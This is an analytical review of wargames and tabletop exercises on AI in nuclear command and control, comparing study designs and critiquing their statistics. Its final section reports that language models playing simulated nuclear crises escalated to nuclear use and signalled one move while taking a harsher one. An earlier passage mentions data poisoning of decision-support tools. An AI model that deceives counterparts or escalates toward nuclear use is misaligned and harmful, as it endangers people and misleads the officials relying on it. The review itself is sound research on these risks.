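A technical expert made the most useful point in the exercise, which was that officials can use the same algorithm either to generate hypotheses or to verify them. If they use it to generate hypotheses, somebody still has to check its suggestion that an attack is coming, but if they use it for verification, they treat its prediction as already checked. Technical participants generally found the first use easier to defend.

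The consequences of a tool's errors depend on how people use its output, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool that monitors a rival's missile bases flags 95 per cent of real attack preparations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent activity, and one case in a hundred is real. Out of 10,000 cases, it will flag 95 of the 100 real ones and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only 16 per cent of its 590 flags will be correct. Analysts who treat each flag as a lead will waste a good deal of time, but an official who treats each one as confirmation will be wrong about five times in six.

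A second source that was independent of the tool and had the same error rates would raise the 16 per cent to about 78 per cent. This is why the American rule requires two kinds of sensor to detect a launch. Data fusion can undermine that rule unnoticed, because a tool that reads the merged stream may inherit the errors of the sensor it seems to confirm. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data for a system to learn from or read, worried IST's players most when officials relied on a single system with fused data. Some proposed going back to the last trusted dataset but were unsure whether that was technically possible.

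### How the design steers the players

IST's players encountered the AI tools in a fixed order, with the attack on decision support planned for round 3.5, just before the targeting round. People who have just seen an enemy corrupt one algorithm are likely to be suspicious of the next, so the attack may explain part of the hostility to DialY. The level of conflict also varied between scenarios, so greater caution in a later round could come from the deeper use of AI, the worsening crisis or fatigue. If half the tables had encountered the targeting tools before the attack, the organisers could have estimated how much the order mattered.

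The tools in IST's exercise existed only as descriptions, as they do in nearly every tabletop. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that no current model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole enterprise in a real crisis, so designers have to leave most of it out. IST's players complained that they lacked accuracy statistics and could not see how the military had tested the systems, so some of their distrust may have been reasonable caution. A serving officer would have trained on the real tool and perhaps watched it get things right for months. Automation bias tends to grow out of such familiarity, so an exercise in which players first encounter a tool on a card is poorly suited to detecting it. Designers could learn more by giving one table a card with a test record and another table the same card without it. Outsiders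 cannot check how much the wording of IST's descriptions mattered, because the published appendix covers only diplomatic measures.

The choice of participants mattered at least as much. Wehsener and colleagues credit the AI researchers with knowing the right questions to ask, and write that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. Participants in a real crisis meeting would be more like those decision-makers.

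The designers' purpose also affected what players talked about. They built the exercise partly to provoke discussion of confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines or shared testing standards that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The sponsoring bureau works on these measures. Wehsener and colleagues report that players kept raising procedures that would build confidence in AI, "as we had hoped". The exercise is therefore not evidence that advisers in a crisis would think of such measures unprompted. Some of the players' observations are still useful. For instance, they noticed that helping an adversary test its AI would make a false alarm less likely but might also help it build better weapons systems.

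Finally, every player faced a crisis involving AI. No control group faced the same crisis without it, so the organisers could not tell whether AI made players more or less willing to escalate.

### A tabletop with a comparison

CSIS tried to provide a comparison by randomly assigning 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, to two groups. Both received the same briefing packet, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew what AI capabilities Purple had, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple was using it.

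In the first round, the groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves, with no statistically significant difference in overall severity. However, the informed group chose the mildest grade of action ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed group. Options of medium severity made up 36 per cent of the informed group's choices and 60 per cent of the uninformed group's. In the discussions, informed players reasoned that Purple's AI would pick up weak signals, while uninformed players preferred to probe. The percentages imply just under 40 choices in each group, or about three each for 13 people.

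In the later rounds, players also chose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Informed players talked about attacking decision-support systems to slow the crisis, while uninformed players leaned towards attacking the weapons themselves. That difference was not significant either, nor was the difference in how players rated the risk of nuclear escalation on a six-point scale.

In the one comparison that reached statistical significance, the uninformed group responded more aggressively to Purple's widespread strikes in round three, though still with conventional weapons. Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", reasoning that a hard strike would make up for what they did not know. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

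That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. The players also talked before choosing, so one persuasive advocate of escalating to de-escalate could have persuaded everyone in a room, and two exercises with two groups each make four rooms at most.

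CSIS's conclusions about AI in general go furthest beyond what its exercise was designed to test. It presents the lack of difference between the groups in round one as contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and adds that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The exercise could not test that view, because Purple had AI in both groups and only what players knew about it varied. The researchers acknowledge that future studies need more conditions, including one with no AI. The players also did not use an AI adviser, so for NC3 the study is relevant to how leaders might react to a rival's automation, but hardly at all to how they would treat their own.

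### What one playing can support

IST describes a single crisis exercise, which is normal for the method. In October 2025, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, held a tabletop exercise on nuclear war between the United States and China. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) report that limited nuclear war "could emerge" from a conventional fight over Taiwan, which is as strong a claim as a single exercise can support. Heritage then ran AI simulations of the conflict. Simulations are a cheap way to add runs, but they are evidence about people only to the extent that the software plays as people do.

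A larger set of human games shows how much a single result might mislead. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that participants played individually before a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The game was about war with several nuclear-armed states and did not examine AI in NC3. Each participant played the United States, AI played the adversaries and allies, and the organisers collected 106 complete playthroughs. Half the players escalated at the first decision, so an organiser who had watched only one playthrough would have been as likely to see American escalation as American restraint.

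Running a game more times would not settle everything. Participants at Livermore pointed out that when a strategy fails in a game, analysts may be unable to tell whether the strategy was wrong, the players applied it badly or the leaders failed to explain it to those carrying it out. The same difficulty arises with an AI adviser, because a team that ignores good advice and loses may have distrusted the machine, misread the card or never discussed the advice.

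A single game can still be influential. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped shift US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Rautenbach also cites an IST tabletop exercise as a useful example of structured simulation, but notes that it was not an experimental wargame.

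### Four futures instead of one crisis

On 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran a scenario exercise in Washington. More than 60 people attended, including the Pentagon's director for NC3 and staff from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). Facilitated groups spent the day reasoning about four scenarios set around 2030.

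*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, a scenario booklet from the Institute for Security and Technology, starts from two uncertainties: how far states will put AI into NC3, and what international rules will govern it.

| World | AI in NC3 | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep, with humans overseeing every stage | Strong; states forbid AI from recommending nuclear targets |
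| AI Arms Race | Deep and hurried; software updates target lists in real time | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Little, mainly in logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, which are hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | Uneven; the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not | Weak, because the states taking most risk will not cooperate |

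Within each of the four worlds, groups considered three functions: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive (continually updated) targeting. Following the booklet's 18 questions, groups summarised their world in a sentence and named the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to bring it about. They then listed risks, opportunities and safeguards, and worked through the three functions. Near the end they said what worried and what excited them most.

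This format can address questions that a crisis exercise cannot. Participants working backwards from a bad future have to ask which procurement decision in 2027 put the software there, while an adviser responding to a missile attack has no reason to. The grid also lets participants compare the same function across different worlds. If adaptive targeting looks dangerous even under strong rules, the function itself is probably the problem, but if it looks dangerous only in the arms race, rules may be enough. Participants can also examine slow changes. In Human-Controlled Stability, analysts suspect that intelligence filtering has come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should, a process that takes years and so cannot be played out in a three-round crisis.

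A crisis exercise makes participants apply their principles when doing so could mean giving something up. Participants discussing Human-Controlled Stability can agree that people must control targeting without giving up anything. In IST's 2023 exercise, an adviser who held the same view had to apply it to a particular tool during a particular emergency. Players in that exercise distinguished testing a system from using it, and they accepted CasX but disagreed over DialY. Crisis exercises also show what information people ask for when they have to make a decision, which can help display designers.

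The Institute for Security and Technology's published results make little use of the grid. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports the organisers' three takeaways from the day: stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions; people urgently need to experiment with decision-support tools under pressure; and no existing framework credibly covers the certification of military AI. None of these compares one world or function with another, although such comparisons are the main reason to build a grid.

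The point about stability was also largely in the materials already. Both worlds with working international rules have "stability" in their names, while the other two are called an arms race and an instability. Near misses caused by AI errors are part of the background in three of the four. Two yes-or-no uncertainties should also produce a world with little AI and no rules, but IST put the uneven world in that place, so nobody had to consider whether states might stay safe without any agreement by leaving AI out. The booklet also urges participants not to "fight the scenario". This keeps arguments about plausibility from taking up the day, but it discourages the objections that make a roundtable useful. Neutral labels would help, as would leaving the outcome blank and having each group argue for how stable its world would be.

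The exercise led to a larger project, with an executive committee and four working groups. Its plenary on 11 May 2026 drew 83 participants, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) says final recommendations will come by late 2026. Austin Long and Jon Wolfsthal, who wrote background papers for the Federation of American Scientists' meetings, are both part of the project, as is Rautenbach. If IST's recommendations match the federation's, some of the agreement will be due to people who contributed to both. To move beyond discussion, IST proposes giving the policy, military and technical communities wargames designed specifically for AI in NC3, so that they can see how decision-support tools perform under pressure.

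## Experimental wargames with human players

In an experimental wargame, different teams play the same crisis under different conditions, such as with and without an AI adviser. One group's decisions show roughly what the other would have done in its place. Researchers use separate groups because players who repeated the crisis would remember the first run.

### How a game becomes an experiment

A study might test whether an AI warning tool makes teams more likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. For each team i, Yᵢ(1) is 1 if the team would order an alert with the tool and 0 if it would not, and Yᵢ(0) is defined the same way for play without the tool. The tool's effect on that team is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Researchers never see both values, because each team plays only one version. But if they assign the versions at random, hawkish and cautious teams are equally likely to get the tool, so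 the difference between the two groups' alert rates is an unbiased estimate of the tool's average effect.

Random assignment is more likely to produce comparable groups when there are many teams, so researchers repeat the game. If 6 of 20 teams are hawkish and researchers split the 20 at random into two groups of ten, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least five of the hawkish teams end up in the same group. With 30 hawkish teams among 100, the chance of an equally lopsided split is below one in ten thousand. The number of teams matters here rather than the number of players, because players who have argued around one table for an hour no longer give independent answers.

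Random assignment does not make the players representative. If the volunteers are all naval officers, it allows a fair comparison between groups of naval officers, but applying the results to presidents requires a separate argument that they would react the same way.

The other features of an experimental game keep the teams' choices comparable. Researchers change only the condition they are studying and keep the rest of the briefing identical. They give every team the same response form, usually with a fixed list of actions. They also avoid adjudication between moves. If a control team decided how each team's air strike had gone, the teams would face different crises in the next move, so their later choices could not be compared.

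### Two countries, four conditions

Schneider's series of wargames on cyber weapons and NC3 is the fullest example. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe 580 players in 115 teams. They call the design "quasi-experimental", a term more often used for studies without random assignment, although they randomly assigned teams to versions of the game.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", with members taking roles such as head of state and minister of defence. Its rival, "Other State", had comparable forces and a comparable economy, as well as its own nuclear weapons. The two states disputed the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many residents were ethnically Other State.

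In scenario 1, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In scenario 2, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The organisers told players that their decisions in scenario 1 had no bearing on scenario 2. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

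Every team also received two handouts, which set the experimental conditions. One stated whether Our State had a cyber exploit against Other State's NC3. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The other handout stated whether Our State's own NC3 had a vulnerability that gave Other State the same power over it. Crossing the two produced four conditions: both, exploit only, vulnerability only and neither. Teams without an exploit or a vulnerability still got a handout stating this, to keep the amount of paper and the mention of cyber constant.

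Teams described their plan in their own words, chose from a list of sixteen actions and stated the outcome they wanted. The actions included diplomacy, sanctions, information operations, mobilisation, special forces, air and maritime attacks, invasion, nuclear alert and nuclear attack. Cyber attacks on civilian targets, military targets and NC3 were separate choices. After each scenario, each player filled in a survey about why they had acted as they did, which let the researchers compare a team's official reasons with its members' own.

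The researchers ran twelve sessions, both online and in person, at institutions including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and universities, and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent of players were American and 73 per cent were men. More than half had at least fifteen years' professional experience, but only 15 per cent identified themselves as cyber experts and 16 per cent as nuclear experts. The organisers advertised a generic "international crisis" game to avoid priming players to think about cyber weapons, although some advertisements mentioned new technologies.

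The game had no opponent and no adjudication, so players never faced the consequences of their choices. It therefore only loosely fits Schneider's own definition of a wargame, which requires consequences. The researchers worried that having a single move would encourage players to use all their capabilities at once. They were partly reassured because many response plans included conditional instructions for how to respond to Other State's actions, and some players said they were saving the cyber exploit for later.

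### What the teams did

| Condition | Scenario 1: nuclear alert | Scenario 1: nuclear use | Scenario 2: nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 0% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Most teams were cautious in scenario 1. They relied on diplomacy and sanctions, moved forces into defensive positions and talked about returning to the status quo. In scenario 2, 85 per cent ordered air attacks, 78 per cent maritime attacks and 81 per cent a nuclear alert, but only 37 per cent invaded in return and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Scenario 2 was more violent by design and every team played it last, so the rise in escalation between scenarios, unlike the differences between conditions, is not an experimental result.

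Crossing the conditions lets researchers estimate each effect twice in one study and see whether either condition changes the effect of the other. In scenario 2, the exploit raised nuclear use by 21 percentage points among teams with no vulnerability and by 11 points among teams with one, an average of 16. The vulnerability made no difference among teams without an exploit, but among teams with an exploit it was associated with a fall in nuclear use from 21 to 11 per cent.

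These percentages come from small samples. Nine per cent of at most 115 teams is about ten teams, and each condition had fewer than 30, so one team accounts for more than three percentage points. The gap between 41 and 38 per cent on alert in scenario 1 could be a difference of one team. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, although no team used nuclear weapons in either condition without an exploit, which makes a coincidence less likely.

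In some teams, players prevented a launch by arguing against it. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use the arsenal. A survey of individuals would have counted that player as favoring a nuclear launch.

### Overconfidence or opportunity

Schneider and colleagues tested three ideas about new technology. If fear drives escalation, teams that might lose control of their weapons would use them early. If uncertainty makes people careful, those teams would hold back. If misplaced certainty is the danger, the teams with the exploit would be more aggressive.

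There was little evidence that fear of the vulnerability led to nuclear use. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, and no team cited worry about the vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use in its response plan. In the vulnerability-only condition, 60 per cent of players in scenario 1 and 48 per cent in scenario 2 said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several doubted that their own weapons would still work, and leaders have less reason to threaten a launch if they are unsure the order will get through.

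The exploit, in contrast, was popular. In scenario 2, 82 per cent of exploit-only teams used it, as did 92 per cent of teams that also had a vulnerability. It also encouraged plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, known as counterforce plans. The researchers found such plans in the written responses of 43 teams. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, nineteen combined it with other kinds of attack, and four proposed only other kinds. Players often described the exploit as less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert, although its purpose was to disarm a nuclear power during an invasion.

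Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more dangerous than fear. I think they are right about the fear, but the overconfidence is harder to establish. Their handout gave the exploit a high probability of success, so a team that attacked may have believed the organisers and taken an opportunity. The handouts also presented the exploit as a fact about Our State's abilities, but the vulnerability as something that "intel reports" and that Other State "assesses" would work. Players who took the vulnerability less seriously may have been responding to this more tentative wording.

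Better evidence comes from players' beliefs that nothing in the briefing justified. In scenario 2, a little over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans, and many of those teams based the whole plan on it. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although the handout said it was unclear how to do so. A follow-up could separate the two explanations by varying the exploit's stated chance of success, for example 50, 70 and 90 per cent. If teams used it as readily at 50 per cent as at 90, overconfidence would be the better explanation.

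The researchers deliberately made the exploit implausibly powerful, and say that only a highly centralised NC3 with few back-ups would be so vulnerable. Earlier studies had mostly found that cyber operations change little in a crisis. If even an extreme exploit had changed nothing, that would have been strong evidence that weaker ones would not matter. But it did have an effect, and because the exploit was so extreme, the size of that effect probably overstates what a realistic one would do.

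### Teams that gave away the launch decision

Worryingly, the vulnerability did lead some teams to delegate launch authority to lower commanders in advance or hand it to machines, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team in scenario 1 told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State about the order. Another wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders", referring to a system that launches automatically if the leadership is destroyed. A third proposed announcing that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

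These teams were trading one danger for another. A dead hand may deter a disabling cyber attack by making it pointless, and it reduces the pressure to strike before the system fails. But it also removes the person who might notice that an apparent attack is not real. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also addresses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, so the players' reasoning was not eccentric.

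Schneider and colleagues support this finding with quotations from the plans and do not give a rate for each condition. The quotations show that experienced people will choose automated launch under some circumstances, but not how much a vulnerability raises the chance. The finding is still in tension with governments' pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Governments made those pledges in peacetime, while the players who gave up control did so during an invasion, after learning that their command system might fail.

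### What carries over from cyber to AI

This game varied cyber technology. No team had an AI adviser, read a machine's assessment of an attack or faced a false alarm, so the 21 per cent figure does not measure the effect of AI on nuclear use.

There are reasons to expect AI decision support to work differently. The exploit was a weapon that players could choose to use, whereas a decision-support tool influences which choices they consider. People also seem to react unusually to cyber attacks. In an interview with the news site The Record, Schneider says that players feel less urge to respond violently to a cyber attack than to a physical one. She suspects that having to work out what happened, and whether it was an accident, creates emotional distance. An AI tool that announces incoming missiles would do nearly the opposite, because it would give people a conclusion before they had worked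 anything out themselves.

The findings on automated launch plans apply to AI better than the game's other findings because they concern automation within NC3 itself. Since players chose automation themselves, these findings offer evidence about when leaders might want machines in the system, but not about how the machines would then affect them. The exploit result also suggests a hypothesis worth testing with AI, that a state becomes more willing to attack an enemy's nuclear forces when it trusts its own targeting software. Researchers could easily adapt the design by replacing the cyber handouts with AI ones and keeping most of the game unchanged.

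### SIGNAL and the comparison with a survey

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, runs in a web browser, which avoids the years it takes to bring 115 teams together. According to the *SIGNAL Game Manual*, by Lakkaraju, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, its developers came from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York sponsored the work.

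Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, compete on a map of hexagons for up to five rounds. They score points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and not losing territory. In each round they first place tokens to signal where they might act and lay cards face down, which may be a bluff. They then play some of those cards, and finally collect income and feed their populations. The rules determine every outcome, so no control team has to decide whether an attack succeeded. This approach to adjudication differs from the cyber game's. Players do face consequences, and each game develops differently, but every game follows the same rules.

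*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Tailored weapons have limited or special effects, such as a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had tailored weapons, including a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon. Orange never had nuclear weapons. The players came from a Berkeley laboratory, the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk and a convenience sample.

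The researchers then put a similar question to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised a fictional leader as a rival planned a military base nearby, an unattributed cyber attack followed and the crisis ended in a nuclear threat. As in the game, chance decided which weapons they and the rival had. Reddie and Goldblum report regression coefficients, which convert to these percentages:

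| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Game: any nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Tailored weapons made no detectable difference in the game, but they roughly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use. (Reddie and Goldblum's "approximately three times as likely" refers to the odds, not the share.) The survey effect was weaker on measures that required a firmer commitment to nuclear use, and it was not statistically significant for ranking nuclear use first. Respondents could select as many options as they liked, so adding a smaller nuclear weapon to the list may have made it easy to include one without favouring it.

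The survey provided good grounds to think tailored weapons dangerous, but the game provided little evidence of this. Reddie and Goldblum interpret the two together as limited support for the idea that such weapons lower the nuclear threshold, which seems to slightly overstate the support from the game data. They also analysed nuclear use player by player and found the same coefficients as for whole games. But that analysis appears to count each game's outcome twice, once for each nuclear-armed player, so it adds no new evidence.

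The game's players had something at stake and may have paid more attention, which are reasons to favour its result. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to online wargame players and survey respondents, 97.5 per cent of the players answered comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent of the respondents. But the SIGNAL comparison changed much more than the level of immersion. The game had different participants, a scoring system and several rounds in which either of two players could launch. Nuclear use was already so common in the game that the new weapons had less room to increase it.

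Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of the SIGNAL games, whereas 9 per cent of teams did so in the more dangerous of Schneider's scenarios. The games had different players and also represented nuclear use differently. In SIGNAL, a nuclear weapon removed coloured hexagons from a stranger's territory in a game with a known last round. In Schneider's cyber game, someone had to propose nuclear use aloud to a cabinet. An experimental wargame can estimate how much a condition changes behaviour within one design, but the overall rate of nuclear use depends too heavily on the design to be treated as a forecast.

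### Hoover's games on AI

Schneider's group has since run a game that varied AI itself, but the AI was in a weapon rather than in NC3. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) report results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They also gave the game to language models. The Hoover archive lists what appears to be the same game as *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, and dates it to between August 2023 and November 2024.

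The players took the roles of senior American officials advising the president during a confrontation near Taiwan in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group, whose commander wanted permission to use a new AI defence system. The system could choose targets and fire by itself, which made the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat, or it could leave the final decision to a human. In the first move, each team was randomly told that the system judged threats correctly either 70–85 or 95–99 per cent of the time, and that the crew had either basic or extensive training. Teams then recommended rules for opening fire.

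In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. China was then either preparing to seize control around Taiwan or calling for calm, with the version chosen at random. Teams chose a response from a list that included diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and military action, but no nuclear option.

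Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the human teams, whereas China's behaviour did. It is surprising that officials would treat a weapon that may be wrong three times in ten much like one that is wrong at most one time in twenty. One possible explanation is that most players wanted a human in control either way, so better accuracy would have changed few of their decisions. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that players generally did not trust the AI and hedged. They preferred human oversight even if it reduced effectiveness somewhat, although nobody wanted a human with no machine assistance. Alternatively, 48 teams may have been too few to reveal a moderate effect.

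The second move also lacks a useful comparison, because every team faced a fatal error by the AI system and none faced the same deaths caused by a sailor. The game therefore cannot show whether leaders respond differently when a machine is to blame. That question matters for nuclear crises, where a government might have to persuade an enemy that an attack was a software fault.

The choices in the game may soon become real. Keating (2026), who took part in a simulated conflict for Vox, notes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the United States is developing fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to counter an invasion of Taiwan. Another Hoover game, more closely related to NC3, examined how the structure of early-warning networks affects stability. It involved more than 200 players over two years, and Schneider's group was still writing up the results when she described it.

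### The missing experiment

In an August 2025 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security, Rautenbach proposed experimental wargames on AI decision support in nuclear crises. He argued that debate focuses too much on fully autonomous weapons and too little on tools that change what people see and how much time they have. He recommended that researchers simplify the game, vary whether players have AI decision support, and run it dozens or hundreds of times. He wanted governments and other funders to support such games now, and to use the findings in regular reviews of national policy and international rules.

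Rautenbach prefers games to surveys because players make decisions over several turns with incomplete information and face consequences. In his commentary, he argues for the method but does not specify conditions, measures or a sample size. He is using experimental wargames in part-time doctoral research at the University of Leicester, according to the European Leadership Network.

There are no known published results from 2025 or 2026 of a human wargame in which AI itself was the experimental variable. The closest earlier results come from Hoover's game, on the accuracy of a ship's defences, and CSIS's game, which varied only what players knew about a rival's AI. Neither game compared leaders with and without an AI adviser in NC3.

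Simply giving half the teams an adviser would not be enough to detect automation bias. If those teams escalated more, they might have been responding to sensible advice, or to having any advice at all. A better design would use three versions of the briefing: raw sensor data alone, the same data with a human analyst's judgement that an attack is likely, and the same data with an identical judgement from software. Half the teams in each version would receive data that supported the judgement, and half would receive data that contradicted it. Automation bias would then appear as

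P(escalate | software, contradicting data) − P(escalate | analyst, contradicting data).

A positive difference would mean that players followed a bad judgement more readily because it came from a machine. The raw-data teams would show how often people escalate on the same evidence with no advice. Every team given advice would also need some practice with its source before the test.

This design has six conditions. With 29 teams in each, about as many as in the cyber game, it would need 174 teams, or about 870 players in teams of five. Schneider's series took three years to reach 580 players, and at that pace this experiment would take about four and a half years. Having each team play both a supported and a contradicted warning would halve the number of players. But a team that had already seen the software make a mistake would probably treat the next warning differently, so the researchers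 would have to randomise the order, and any comparison limited to first warnings would include half as many teams.

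## Simulated crises played by language models

Researchers can have language models play a nuclear crisis repeatedly for the price of the computing, whereas assembling 174 teams of officials would take years. However, a single sentence in the instructions can change how the models behave. Studies since 2024 have reported nuclear use in anything from almost none of the models' decisions to 95 per cent of games. Much of that range comes from how the researchers built the games and counted the results.

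### How a game runs

The researcher starts with a role prompt, a set of standing instructions that gives the model a part, such as the leader of a fictional nuclear power, and explains what the player may do. The program then adds a description of the balance of forces, who holds which territory and what both sides have done so far. The model replies with a move, usually along with its reasoning. Depending on the design, it either chooses the move from a menu or writes its own.

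A formula, a person or another language model then determines the outcome of the moves. The program writes the outcome into a new prompt, and the next turn begins. A model has only the information about earlier turns that the program includes in its prompt, so the designer also decides how much of the history is available to each simulated leader.

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can lead to talks in one run and a missile strike in another, so researchers run each game several times. The model starts each run with no memory of the others. Ten runs show how much one model's decisions vary, but they are still a sample of one player, not ten.

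### The 2024 starting point

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each run, the same model played all eight fictional nations. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 or before.

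The game lasted 14 turns. In each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences, whichever model was playing. In the prompts, Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. They ran the game ten times per model from each of three starting points: one neutral, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

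No model de-escalated significantly over the course of the game in any scenario. From the neutral start, nuclear actions made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, 0.20 per cent of Llama-2-Chat's and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's. GPT-3.5's nations took so many actions that its rate amounted to 1.2 nuclear actions per run. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 per run and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

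Counts of the gravest actions are a better guide to danger in this study than its main measure, the escalation score. The score adds up the weights of each nation's actions in a turn: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for a status-quo action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation that takes more actions therefore tends to score higher. From the neutral start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear action and Llama-2-Chat took both kinds. The published counts imply that GPT-4's nations took roughly three times as many actions.

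Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that they did not sufficiently test models without conflicting goals, a gap that became important two years later. Letting a language model describe the consequences is also risky. If it describes a routine naval exercise as a provocation, the other nations will respond to a provocation that no player intended. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such games can fail. He argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can check.

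### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

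Both players went through the same steps each turn without seeing the other's choice:

1. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next action and states its confidence.
3. In the decision phase, it issues a public signal of what it intends and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. It also explains how the action fits its forecast.
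4. The program reveals both actions, shifts territory between the two states and reduces their forces.

The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions of the options.

Recording the signal and the action separately lets researchers measure deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70 per cent of its actions at middle levels went further than it had signalled. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. That may be right, but sorting moves by the action's level of escalation will produce some of the same pattern by itself, because higher actions have more room to exceed their signals.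 Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

The paper gives nuclear behaviour for each model as a share of its 14 appearances, with self-play counting as two:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
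| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95 per cent figure as threats, but the paper describes it as use.

Even the paper's figure may be slightly too high for actual strikes, because Payne's ladder ranks some threats above tactical strikes. Threatening to destroy cities has a value of 850 and a final warning 950, while tactical strikes range from 450 to 725. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would therefore count under "tactical use". Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, but the table does not show whether a strike followed.

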